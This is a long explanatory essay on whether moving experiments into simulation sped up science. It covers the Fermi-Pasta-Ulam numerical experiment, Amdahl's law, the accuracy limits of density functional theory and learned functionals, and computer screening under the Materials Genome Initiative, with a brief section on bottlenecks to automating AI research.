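# Did moving experiments into simulation speed up science? The record of computational chemistry, bioinformatics, lattice QCD and climate modelling, and what it suggests for automated AI research

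## What does it mean for a science to move its experiments into a computer?

Several sciences now do much of their experimental work on computers. A chemist can calculate the energy of a molecule that nobody has made, and a climate scientist can double the carbon dioxide in a model atmosphere and see how much the model planet warms. A simulation science is a field in which many or most experiments are calculations rather than operations on physical objects. Some fields have worked this way for decades, long enough to ask whether discovery sped up and, where it didn't, what held it back. The question is also relevant to AI research, where researchers run almost all of their experiments on computers and hand a growing share of the work to AI systems.

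Computer simulation started in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that computes a mathematical model's approximate behaviour step by step. The result is approximate because a computer cannot handle continuous space and time, so the programmer divides both into small steps. Smaller steps reduce the numerical error, which is the difference between the computer's output and the exact solution of the equations. Even an exact solution would leave the model error, which is the difference between the equations and nature.

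### The first numerical experiment

Physicists and astronomers used machines for calculation well before they used them for experiments. In the 1930s they adapted IBM accounting machines to compute the motions of planets, and the wartime atomic bomb project also relied on computation. In the essay *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu, a historian of computational physics, still dates the field's birth to 1953, because that year a pure calculation first led to a discovery that nobody expected.

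It happened at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on a computer named MANIAC. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, put the machine's memory at five kilobytes and its speed at thousands of calculations a second. Enrico Fermi had the idea of using it to test a piece of physics, and he worked on the problem with John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou, who programmed the machine and ran it. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, describe a string that they modelled as a row of up to 64 point masses, with springs between neighbours and both ends fixed. In one version each mass obeyed this equation:

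ẍᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

Here xᵢ is the displacement of mass i and ẍᵢ is its acceleration. The first bracket is the pull of ordinary springs. The second is a small nonlinear correction, and the team set its strength, α, so that it was at most about a tenth of the ordinary force. Without the correction, a string that starts in the shape of a single sine wave (its first mode) vibrates in that shape forever. Statistical physics predicts that the correction will make energy leak into the higher modes, which have more humps, until every mode holds an equal share on average. The team wanted to measure how quickly that happened.

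At first the energy spread to mode 2, then to mode 3 and onwards. Then it stopped spreading and moved back and forth among a few low modes, and eventually mode 1 returned to within one per cent of its starting value. Dauxois (2008) writes in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady* that the early results looked as everyone expected, and that the return was noticed only because somebody forgot to stop the computer.

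A faulty program could have produced the same result, so the team checked that the total energy stayed constant. They also ran the ordinary string without the correction, and it still behaved correctly to about one per cent after 10,000 steps or more. Some physicists suspected instead that the runs had been too short to see the energy spread. According to *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), much longer runs that Tsingou published with James Tuck in 1972 made this unlikely. The suspicion is partly right on far longer time scales, though. In the account that Lepri and colleagues favour, the string stays almost indistinguishable from a special system that can be solved exactly for a very long time, and drifts only slowly towards equal sharing of energy.

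Explaining the result took much longer than computing it. Ten years passed before Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal traced the returns to solitons, solitary waves that keep their shape and behave much like particles. The calculation now takes about fifteen lines of code, by Dauxois's count.

Physicists call this a numerical experiment. They set up a system in a program, run it and measure what happens, because nobody can deduce the outcome from the equations. In the string experiment, the question was about the equations themselves, so model error could not affect the answer. It could have if the team had claimed that a real crystal behaves this way.

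### Replacing experiments, choosing them, and going where none can go

The phrase "moving into simulation" covers three rather different practices.

The most literal meaning is replacement, in which a calculation supplies a number that somebody would otherwise have measured. John von Neumann, who designed the family of computers that included MANIAC, argued for using computers in physics on the ground that many difficult experiments served only to find facts that ought to follow from known theory. A simulation that replaces an experiment must be very reliable, because no later measurement will catch its errors. Trust in simulation has grown strong in some areas of physics. *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"* (Dauxois, Peyrard and Ruffo, 2005) notes that researchers have sometimes doubted a laboratory result because a simulation contradicted it.

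A more modest use of simulation is to choose which experiments to run, while the laboratory still does the decisive ones. In high-throughput screening, a program calculates the properties of thousands of candidate materials or molecules, and chemists make the few that look best. Even a rather inaccurate calculation can be useful here. If one candidate in a hundred works, but half of those the program selects do, chemists make an average of two compounds per success instead of a hundred. A simulation meant to replace the experiment would be useless with that error rate. However, the laboratory must still test the selected candidates, so its pace still limits the research.

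The remaining practice is to use simulation to study what no experiment can reach. Researchers cannot collide two galaxies or warm a second Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation in the physical sciences is usually used this way, when data are sparse and the experiment is impossible in principle, impractical or unethical. It makes little sense to ask how much faster simulation is in such cases, because there was no slower method before it. Researchers also have the least to check their results against in these cases.

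### What "faster" can mean

Saying that computation sped up a science can mean that it led to more calculations, better predictions, or more findings and products. Calculations are the easiest to count, for example as runs per day, molecules per week or arithmetic operations per dollar. Predictions improve when computed values come closer to measured ones. The public pays for the findings and products, such as an established fact about nature, a battery material in use or a drug that works.

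Hopes have often rested on the first of these. The physicist Kenneth Wilson thought in 1983 that universities' capacity for scientific computing could grow more than ten-million-fold in a decade. In *Needed: more computers in universities* (1983), he expected simulation to move on from systems simple enough to solve by hand to "problems of real-life complexity", including turbulence and the chemical bond.

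How much such a gain in computing power improves predictions depends on the method. In a fluid simulation on a three-dimensional grid, halving the distance between grid points gives eight times as many points, and the time step usually has to halve as well, so the calculation needs sixteen times as much computing. Ten million times the computing power therefore allows a grid about 56 times finer. In methods that average over random samples, the statistical error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the same increase makes it about 3,000 times smaller. Neither improvement reduces the model error, except where a finer grid lets researchers compute a process, such as cloud formation, that they previously had to approximate with a rule of thumb.

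A better prediction leads to a product only when not knowing the predicted quantity was the obstacle. A company that knows the exact voltage of a new battery material still has to work out how to make it by the tonne. A simulation can also advance science without improving any predictions. MANIAC had little computing power, and the string it simulated was a crude model of a solid, but the calculation opened a branch of physics.

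### Five possible limits

A science that has moved its experiments into a computer may still be limited by model error, data, compute, checking, or steps that stay physical. When model error is the limit, a bigger computer only makes the wrong answer more precise, and progress requires better equations.

Data are the limit when a simulation needs measured starting conditions, or when a method learns from examples and too few exist. Schneider, Altintas and Atkins (2024), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery With AI-Aided Automation*, point out that standard AI tools mostly need labelled examples, and that it is hard to get enough of them for many scientific problems. In other cases compute is the limit, because researchers know and trust the equations but lack the computing power to solve them accurately enough.

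Checking covers both verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which tests whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up disciplines at different rates, depending on how far each can overcome the checking bottleneck, with formal and theoretical fields ahead at first. Some evidence for this comes from the degree–diameter problem in mathematics, which is to find the largest possible network given limits on the number of links per node and the number of steps between any two nodes. A computer can both propose such a network and test it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, counted 192 new records in the problem's public table between January and early October 2026, spread over 80 of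 its 126 entries. He adds that older records are incomplete and that the count does not establish AI as the cause. Even mathematics can develop a backlog, though. After OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with computer-checked proofs, DeBardeleben saw the slow part of the work shift to independent review, correction and absorption by other mathematicians.

Physical steps are the hardest to speed up in the life sciences. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine tasks, of which only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. In the reports it collects, an AI system went from literature search to finished computational experiments in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people. An automated protein engineering project,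 which had to make and test real proteins, took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve. Some of that time was spent waiting for deliveries, and the project's developers thought continuous operation might shorten it to a week or two.

### Amdahl's law

The gain from speeding up one stage of a process depends on how much of the total time that stage used to take. This rule comes from computer engineering, where Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He estimated that even if a specialised machine cut that share by half or slightly more, housekeeping alone would limit the overall speed-up to five to seven times, however many processors shared the rest.

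His paper has no equation, but the argument now goes by the name of Amdahl's law and has a standard formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the formula, p is the share of the original time that the improved stage took, s is how many times faster that stage has become, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If a ten-year research programme spends three years on trials, and computation makes those trials 100 times faster, then p = 0.3, s = 100 and S = 1/(0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.4. The trials now take eleven days, but the rest of the programme still takes seven years. Making the trials instantaneous would save only those eleven days.

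Few measurements exist of how researchers divide their time, but there are some for computer systems research, which is itself largely digital. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 doctoral students in which designing algorithms took 21.5% of research time and evaluating them took 20.1%. If AI did both instantly, research would go about 1.7 times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to science at large, assuming that 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step after another. Under that assumption, science could go at most ten times faster, and only if the routine work took no time. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, which the paper describes as plausible, science would go only about five times faster.

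The law also applies when several stages speed up by different amounts, and the stage that speeds up least then limits the overall gain most. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI might make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical ones up to 25 times faster. At those upper limits, a project that divided its time equally between the two would finish 40 times faster. If 5% of the time went instead to something nobody can speed up, such as the growth of an animal, and the rest were split equally, the project would finish less than 14 times faster.

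Optimists can fairly object that all this assumes a fixed amount of work. When a stage becomes faster, people do more of it, and the extra work can shorten other stages. If thousands of simulated trials exposed design faults early enough to cut the remaining seven years to five, the ten-year programme would run about twice as fast instead of 1.4 times as fast. Justin Rattner of Intel described a similar effect in computing in a 2007 note accompanying a reprint of Amdahl's paper. He observed that on larger problems the sequential share becomes negligible, so very large numbers of processors work efficiently. Schneider and colleagues expect that automating the entire cycle, from model to experiment to data and back to the model, will speed it up, "often by orders of magnitude", because people will no longer have to step in. The formula allows for that, provided that no slow stage remains in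 the cycle.

### Why AI researchers care

AI research seems to have no slow stage, because the thing it studies is itself a program. In an all-digital research loop, AI systems would propose, run and judge AI experiments on computers and use the results to build better AI systems. The loop would never wait for a cell culture or a clinical trial, and each round would improve the system doing the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress in software alone, with no new hardware, could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster. The researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less sure that the delays would vanish, and named compute for large experiments, the collection of real-world data and the running time of experiments as likely bottlenecks. Early figures cover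 only the volume of work. DeBardeleben notes that by the middle of August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and its experimenters were each running more experiments than ever. He cautions that extra compute may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that throughput does not necessarily become scientific progress.

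## How accurate did computational chemistry become, and what stopped it from becoming more accurate?

Computational chemistry is an unusual case of model error because chemists have had the right equation since 1926. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei and, apart from relativistic corrections for heavy elements, covers every bond and reaction. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were known, and that the only difficulty was that the resulting equations were "much too complicated to be soluble". He called for approximate methods that would not need too much computation. Jones (2020), in *Density Functional Theory for the Correlated*, considers this a good description of density functional theory (DFT), the method chemists and materials scientists now use most. He admits, though, that he and many others ignored the part about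 computation.

### Why nobody can solve the equation exactly

The solution of the Schrödinger equation is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so the wavefunction of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates. On a coarse grid with ten points per coordinate, storing the wavefunction of a water molecule, which has 10 electrons, takes 10³⁰ numbers. Benzene has 42 electrons, so its wavefunction takes 10¹²⁶ numbers, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Kohn, in his *Nobel Lecture*, called this growth an exponential wall.

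Chemists therefore approximate the wavefunction or avoid it. Coupled cluster theory approximates it. The calculation starts from a picture in which each electron feels only the average repulsion of the others, and then adds corrections for electrons that avoid each other in pairs and in threes. The standard version, CCSD(T), estimates the corrections for threes instead of computing them in full. It is usually accurate enough for chemists to treat its results as the reference for small, ordinary molecules. DFT avoids the wavefunction and is much cheaper for large molecules:

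| Method | Growth of cost with size N | Cost of doubling the molecule | What a billion times more compute allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, simpler versions | N³ | 8 times | a molecule 1,000 times larger |
| DFT, hybrid versions | N⁴ | 16 times | about 180 times larger |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | about 19 times larger |
| Exact solution | exponential | the square of the old cost | 30 more electrons, if each one doubles the cost |

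Jones estimates that computing power grows by three orders of magnitude per decade, so the last column covers about thirty years of progress. Compute is plainly the limit on coupled cluster theory. A chemist who doubts a CCSD(T) result for a small molecule can get closer to the exact answer by including further corrections, but these require even more compute.

### Replacing the wavefunction with the density

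The electron density, n(r), is the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point r. It depends on only three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the ground state, the state of lowest energy, contains all the information in the much more complicated wavefunction.

Their first theorem is that the density n determines the potential in which the electrons move, which in a molecule is the pull of the nuclei. Suppose two different potentials, V₁ and V₂, gave the same ground-state density. No state has a lower energy than the ground state, so calculating the energy of each system's wavefunction in the other's potential gives E₁ < E₂ + ∫(V₁ − V₂)n and E₂ < E₁ + ∫(V₂ − V₁)n. Adding the two inequalities gives E₁ + E₂ < E₁ + E₂, which is impossible. The density therefore determines the potential (up to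 a constant), which determines the Schrödinger equation and, through it, all the system's other properties.

In their second theorem, Hohenberg and Kohn showed that the energy is a functional of the density and is lowest at the true density. A functional is a rule that turns a whole function into one number. Part of the energy functional depends on the nuclei and is easy to calculate. The rest is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody has a usable formula for it.

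Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the theory practical in 1965 by leaving as little as possible unknown. They imagined electrons that do not repel one another but have the same density as the real ones, and split the energy like this:

E[n] = T₀[n] + ∫ n(r) [V(r) + ½Φ(r)] dr + Eₓc[n]

T₀ is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, and Φ is the electrostatic potential of the electron cloud. A computer can calculate both. The remaining energy is Eₓc, the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the ways electrons avoid each other. The program starts with an estimated density, calculates the potential acting on an imaginary electron, solves a separate equation for each electron, adds up the resulting densities and repeats the process with the new total density. It stops when the density no longer changes.

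The exchange-correlation energy, Eₓc, is a small part of the total energy, but it is large compared with the energy differences that decide chemical reactions. Kohn and Sham's approximation treats each point in a molecule as if it belonged to a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. They warned, "We do not expect an accurate description of chemical bonding." It described bonding better than they expected. Jones explains that each electron keeps others away from a region around it, and that the charge missing from this region always adds up to one electron. The energy depends only on the region's average over all directions. In his example of a nitrogen atom, the approximation gets the shape of the region badly wrong, but the exchange energy is off by only about 10%.

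More compute cannot remove an error in Eₓc, because the user supplies the formula for it. Finer grids and larger sets of mathematical functions shrink the numerical error until programs from different groups agree closely, but any error in the chosen formula remains. DFT also lacks a series of successive corrections like the one in coupled cluster theory.

Finding the exact functional by brute force looks hopeless too. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that any method that computes it quickly and very accurately for every system could also quickly solve every problem in the class QMA. Computer scientists believe that some of these problems would take too long to solve even on a quantum computer. However, the proof allows for specially designed magnetic fields, and chemistry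 needs less accuracy than the proof assumes. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) stresses that such worst-case results do not show how far practical calculations are from the limit.

### What one kilocalorie is worth

Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol, about 1% of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, "chemical accuracy". They need errors this small because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. The rate of a reaction with an energy barrier E is roughly proportional to exp(−E/RT), where T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(1/0.593), or about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160.

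If a reaction takes an hour, a calculation that puts its energy barrier 1 kcal/mol too high will predict more than five hours. An error of 3 kcal/mol changes the prediction to almost a week if the barrier is too high, or to 23 seconds if it is too low.

Errors matter less in comparisons. If a functional underestimates the barriers of two similar reactions by the same amount, the errors cancel and the chemist still learns which is faster. Much of DFT's practical value comes from this cancellation, which works less well the more the two reactions differ.

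### The ladder of approximations

Users choose among hundreds of functionals. The physicist John Perdew and his colleagues arranged them on a "Jacob's ladder" according to the information each one uses. The lowest rung is Kohn and Sham's local density approximation, which binds many molecules too strongly. Generalised gradient approximations (GGAs) also use the steepness of the density, and meta-GGAs add the kinetic energy of the electrons at each point. Hybrid functionals include some exchange energy calculated exactly from the electrons' individual wavefunctions, which makes the computing time grow as N⁴. The double hybrids, on the highest rung, use still more of wavefunction theory, and their computing time grows as N⁵ or faster.

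*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the errors of widely used functionals on GMTKN55, a standard collection of about 1,500 reaction energies and other energy differences. The table gives these errors in kcal/mol. The overall figure is a weighted average over all 55 parts of the collection, and the last column converts the typical barrier error into an error in the reaction rate at 25 °C.

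| Functional | Rung | Atomisation energies | Reaction barriers | Overall | Rate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | GGA | 7.56 | 7.84 | 8.35 | 560,000 |
| r²SCAN | meta-GGA | 3.88 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 140,000 |
| B97M-V | meta-GGA | 2.87 | 4.15 | 5.56 | 1,100 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 3.21 | 5.10 | 6.38 | 5,500 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 2.08 | 1.33 | 3.23 | 9 |

Functionals on higher rungs are generally more accurate, but a well-made meta-GGA beats B3LYP, a hybrid from the early 1990s that sits one rung higher and is still among the most popular functionals in chemistry. Even ωB97M-V, one of the best hybrids, does not reach chemical accuracy for reaction barriers.

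Hybrids may not get much better. In *COACH*, Liang and Head-Gordon (2026) systematically searched the possible formulas for one family of hybrids and fitted 73 coefficients to a large database. Their functional's average error was 13% lower than that of ωB97M-V. They think this suggests that the family is near its limit, and expect further substantial progress to require richer information about the electrons. They also think that no functional can be simple, accurate and widely applicable at once, and that even the exact functional would probably be too complicated to have much practical advantage over wavefunction methods.

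### Where the standard functionals fail

Some errors are far larger than the averages suggest, and one of the worst involves a single electron. The ion H₂⁺ consists of two protons that share one electron. When the protons are far apart, the energy should be that of one hydrogen atom and one bare proton, whether the electron sits on one proton or is split equally between them. Cohen, Mori-Sánchez and Yang show in *A Fractional View of the Exchange-Correlation Functional* that common functionals give too low an energy when the electron is split. Sim, Song and Burke (2018) list the errors at a distance of 5 ångströms (half a nanometre) in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*. PBE, a popular GGA, is off by 50 kcal/mol, B3LYP by 41, and the much newer hybrid MN15 by 36.

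Chemists call this delocalisation error, because the functional favours electrons that spread out. Cohen and colleagues link it to calculated barriers that are too low and, more tentatively, to errors in ordinary organic chemistry. When a ring and a carbon–carbon double bond join to form a small cage-shaped molecule, the functional BLYP gets the energy wrong by about 20 kcal/mol and PBE by about 10, although the product's carbon–carbon bonds are ordinary.

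Standard functionals also do badly when several arrangements of the electrons matter equally. In a stretched hydrogen molecule, for example, one electron has spin up and the other spin down, and either is equally likely to be on the left atom. A similar problem occurs in strongly correlated materials, which include many compounds of transition metals, rare earths and actinides. Some transition metal oxides are insulators because repulsion between the electrons keeps them on their own atoms, but standard functionals predict that these oxides are metals. Jones notes that a practical definition of "strongly correlated" is "not described well by DFT". A common correction adds an energy penalty, U, for electrons that crowd onto the same atom. Researchers can estimate U by calculation or fit it to experiments, but fitting it adjusts the theory to the material they wanted to predict.

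### Better energies, worse densities?

Designers of empirical functionals fit adjustable coefficients to known energies, and after 2000 some functionals had dozens of them. The energies improved, but the exact functional would give the right electron density as well as the right energy. In *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) tested whether functionals were getting closer to the exact one by calculating the densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals. The densities became more accurate until the early 2000s and then less accurate, which the team attributed to designers giving up physical rigour for flexible fitting. A functional that gives a wrong density can still give the right energy if two errors cancel, but users cannot count on that cancellation in molecules unlike the ones in the fit.

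Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, objected that the test systems were unlike ordinary chemistry. Thirteen of the fourteen have the electron arrangement of helium or beryllium, and ten carry charges from +3 to +8, which take far more energy to produce than ordinary reactions supply. He also noted that all nine straying functionals came from one research group, and that the energies in the comparison came from molecules outside the test set. When he compared energy and density errors for the same ions, M06-2X, a functional that had ranked very low, did well.

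Sim and colleagues added that there are endless ways to measure the error in a density, and that the ranking of functionals depends on the measure chosen. They prefer to measure how much the wrong density changes the energy. This effect is small for the atoms and ions in the 2017 test but large for many reaction barriers and stretched bonds. For the reaction of OH with N₂, PBE puts the barrier 29 kcal/mol too low, but using a better density with the same functional reduces the error to 9 kcal/mol.

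Chen, Truhlar and He (2026) tested this more directly in *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*. They trained the same small neural network twice as a correction to SCAN, a meta-GGA. When they trained it on energies alone, its densities were worse than SCAN's, and so were its energies for 103 molecules, with an average error of 7.1 kcal/mol against SCAN's 3.7. When they added accurate densities to the training, the density error fell to less than half of SCAN's and the energy error to 3.3 kcal/mol. They also refitted MN15, and their version was more accurate than the original on energies outside the fit and had a density error 22 times smaller. Donald Truhlar's group at Minnesota had developed the functionals that Medvedev and colleagues criticised, so his co-authorship makes these results somewhat more convincing. Kepp was right that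 14 compact atoms and ions were not enough evidence against a whole field, but the danger that Medvedev and colleagues described is real.

### Learned functionals

Neural networks can also replace most of the handwritten formula for Eₓc. The best-known example is Skala, which Luise and colleagues developed at Microsoft. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had calculated themselves with wavefunction methods of CCSD(T) quality. Those methods are too slow for large molecules, but a functional trained on small molecules can be applied to larger ones. Compute can therefore reduce the functional's error indirectly, by producing better reference data for training.

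The current version, Skala 1.1, has an overall error of 2.80 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V. It needs about as much computation as a meta-GGA, while hybrids need three to six times more. On a separate set of 200 atomisation energies, its average error is 1.23 kcal/mol, or 0.92 without the 17 molecules with strongly mixed electron arrangements. Training on more data helped, since the first version, with about 150,000 training examples and a slightly different network, had an overall error of 3.89.

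Results against laboratory measurements are less impressive. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tested ten functionals on four sets of experimental energies. Skala 1.1 had an average error of 2.30 kcal/mol, slightly worse than ωB97M-V (2.23) and the 2008 functional M06-2X (2.21). Skala was very good at atomisation energies and poor at ionisation energies. The team's own learned functional, ROSE, had the lowest error, 1.98, though developers' comparisons tend to favour their own product. They also say that about two thirds of Skala's training reactions are not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

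Skala improves on earlier functionals mainly for molecules made of the lighter, non-metallic elements. On transition metals it is about as good as established functionals, and Luise and colleagues say that generating accurate training data at scale is still an obstacle for strongly correlated systems. Solids need other tools. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, note that the choice of functional can leave predicted rates of ammonia synthesis uncertain by a factor of up to 100. They trained a functional on molecules and on computationally demanding reference calculations for metal surfaces. Standard functionals have long put carbon monoxide in the hollows between platinum surface atoms, while experiments find it on top of them. The new functional predicted the correct position, even when the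 team removed all data on platinum metal and its surfaces from the training.

Smaller projects suggest that the kind of data can matter as much as the amount. In *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies*, Paul, Kanungo and colleagues (2026) needed training data from only five atoms and three molecules to compete with SCAN, because they trained on the exact potential at every point in space as well as on energies. In *Overfitting by design*, Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and colleagues (2026) reached errors of 1 kcal/mol with as few as eight training configurations, but their functional is only for water.

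### Force fields that inherit the error

A machine-learned force field is a surrogate model that predicts the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms, without modelling the electrons. It is usually trained on many DFT calculations, and it runs so much faster than DFT that chemists can simulate many more atoms over much longer periods.

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes OMol25, the largest collection of training data for molecules. Meta and its partners used billions of processor-core hours to run more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. All the calculations used the ωB97M-V functional, so a force field that reproduced OMol25 perfectly would still have that functional's errors. Even so, it may be an improvement for a chemist who could previously use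 only a less computationally demanding functional for a large molecule.

Better training data can make machine-learned force fields more accurate. *Reactive Chemistry at Unrestricted Coupled Cluster Level* (2025) reports a force field for gas-phase reactions trained on coupled cluster calculations for 3,119 arrangements of atoms. Training on coupled cluster instead of DFT improved the accuracy of its reaction barriers by more than 0.1 electronvolts, or 2.3 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in the reaction rate at room temperature. Because the computing time for coupled cluster grows as N⁷, this training set is far smaller than the set of 140 million DFT calculations.

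Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* that a potential can exceed the accuracy of its training data. They trained one network on several wavefunction methods for ammonia and combined its outputs with a formula that chemists already use to estimate the result of a better calculation. The error was 0.017 kcal/mol, one fifth of the error of the best method in the training data. In another test, they used two coupled cluster calculations to find the best setting for a family of DFT functionals, which cut a barrier error from 1.23 to 0.05 kcal/mol. In both cases the extra accuracy came from knowledge beyond the training data, and the demonstrations so far cover only very small molecules.

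### What did DFT speed up?

According to Jones, DFT had little impact before 1990. The physicist Volker Heine later called his failure to see its importance the second big mistake of his life. Chemists changed their minds after a congress in 1991, when a new GGA predicted atomisation energies better than some wavefunction methods that needed more computing time. More than 200,000 publications on DFT appeared between 1990 and mid-2020, and Sim and colleagues estimate that more than 30,000 papers a year use it. The better functional contributed to this growth, along with faster computers and easy-to-use programs.

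Paper counts measure activity, and nobody can say how fast chemistry would have moved without DFT. The strongest case for a speed-up is in working out molecular structures. In tests by Luise and colleagues, revPBE had an average error of 0.014 ångströms in the bond lengths of light molecules, about 1% of a typical bond, and several newer functionals had roughly half that error. A chemist can calculate the shape of a molecule that nobody has made, or of an intermediate that exists too briefly to isolate, and compare dozens of variants in the time it would take to synthesise one.

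The accuracy of computed energies improved much more slowly than computing power. On the experimental energies that Kulaev and colleagues used, B3LYP has an average error of 3.5 kcal/mol and the best functional of 2026 has an error of 2.0. Computing power grew about a billionfold in the three decades between the two functionals, by Jones's rule, and chemists used most of it for larger molecules, longer simulations and more candidates. They still have to get reliable reaction rates from measurements or, for small molecules, from coupled cluster theory. Luise and colleagues write that computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. They still describe the move from laboratory experiments to discovery by computer as something that better functionals would make possible.

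## Did computer screening deliver new materials twice as fast?

In June 2011 President Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative (MGI), in which several US agencies would combine simulation, shared data and experiments to develop new materials. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) set the goal of deploying advanced materials "at least twice as fast as possible today" and for much less money. A new class of material then typically took 10 to 20 years to get from first research to first use, and the lithium-ion battery took 20. The document attributed the delay partly to trial and error in the laboratory and proposed doing some of those experiments on computers, although it said simulations were not yet accurate enough.

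The agencies spent more than $500 million on the initiative in its first five years, according to *The First Five Years of the Materials Genome Initiative* (2016) from NIST, the US standards agency. Screening became far faster, and a few metal alloys reached the market much sooner than usual. But no study has shown that new materials in general now reach the market twice as fast, and for years nobody could have checked, because the initiative started without a measured baseline.

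### The missing baseline

Benchmarks were deferred in the 2011 document. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) noted that the goal is hard to measure without knowing how long new materials currently take to reach the market, and that there was no consistent way to find out. It proposed dividing the process into four stages. Design ends with a candidate composition, and development takes that candidate from laboratory samples to pilot scale. Manufacturing covers trials at production scale and ends with a fixed process and a specification. Deployment ends with the first commercial use.

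For *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (2018), Scott, Walsh and colleagues interviewed more than 100 industry experts to quantify the stages. They also asked how long each stage would take if companies had much better data, models and shared tools.

| Stage | Years in 2018 | Years with better data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Development | 3.0 | 2.0 |
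| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Deployment | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | 10.2 | 6.6 |

By Amdahl's law, these figures mean that screening alone can speed up development only a little. If design took no time, developing a material would still take 7.6 years, which is only 1.3 times faster. Even in the experts' optimistic scenario, where every stage improves, development is about 1.5 times faster, short of the goal of doubling the speed.

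The experts were more optimistic about cost. About ten projects start for every material that reaches the market, and the experts thought better tools could reduce that to five. Together with savings within each stage, this would cut the cost of a successful material, including the cost of capital, by 71%. So computation may help more by preventing failures than by shortening the projects that succeed.

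These are opinions that Scott and colleagues collected seven years after the initiative began, so they are a late baseline. The average also masks large differences between industries. New chemicals took about five years, so a shift of research towards chemicals would lower the average even if no project went faster.

### How a screening pipeline works

A screening programme usually starts from known crystals. A program replaces their elements with others that carry the same charge, which quickly produces millions of structures that may never have existed. DFT, or a faster model trained on DFT, then adjusts the positions of the atoms in each structure to minimise its energy, and calculates that energy.

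A low energy is not enough to make a compound stable, because its atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. To check this for two elements, A and B, one can plot the energy of each known compound against its composition and stretch a string underneath the points. The string is called the convex hull, and the compounds that touch it are stable. The distance of a candidate above the hull is

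ΔE = E − Σ wᵢEᵢ

where E is the candidate's energy per atom, Eᵢ is the energy per atom of each competing compound, and wᵢ is the share of the atoms that would end up in that compound. Suppose the pure elements have an energy of zero and the compound AB has −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate A₃B could split into pure A and AB, with half the atoms in each, and that mixture has an energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If the candidate has −0.45, it lies 0.05 eV above the hull and could lower its energy by splitting up. If it has −0.55, it is stable and the string moves down to meet it.

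The competitors' energies come from databases such as the Materials Project at Berkeley, which in 2016 held calculated properties for more than 66,000 crystalline compounds and had over 20,000 users. A hull can only include compounds that somebody has calculated, so a candidate may look stable because its real competitor is missing. The usual calculation also leaves out the effects of temperature. Some materials above the hull still last indefinitely, such as diamond, which has a higher energy than graphite. Many screeners therefore accept candidates slightly above the hull.

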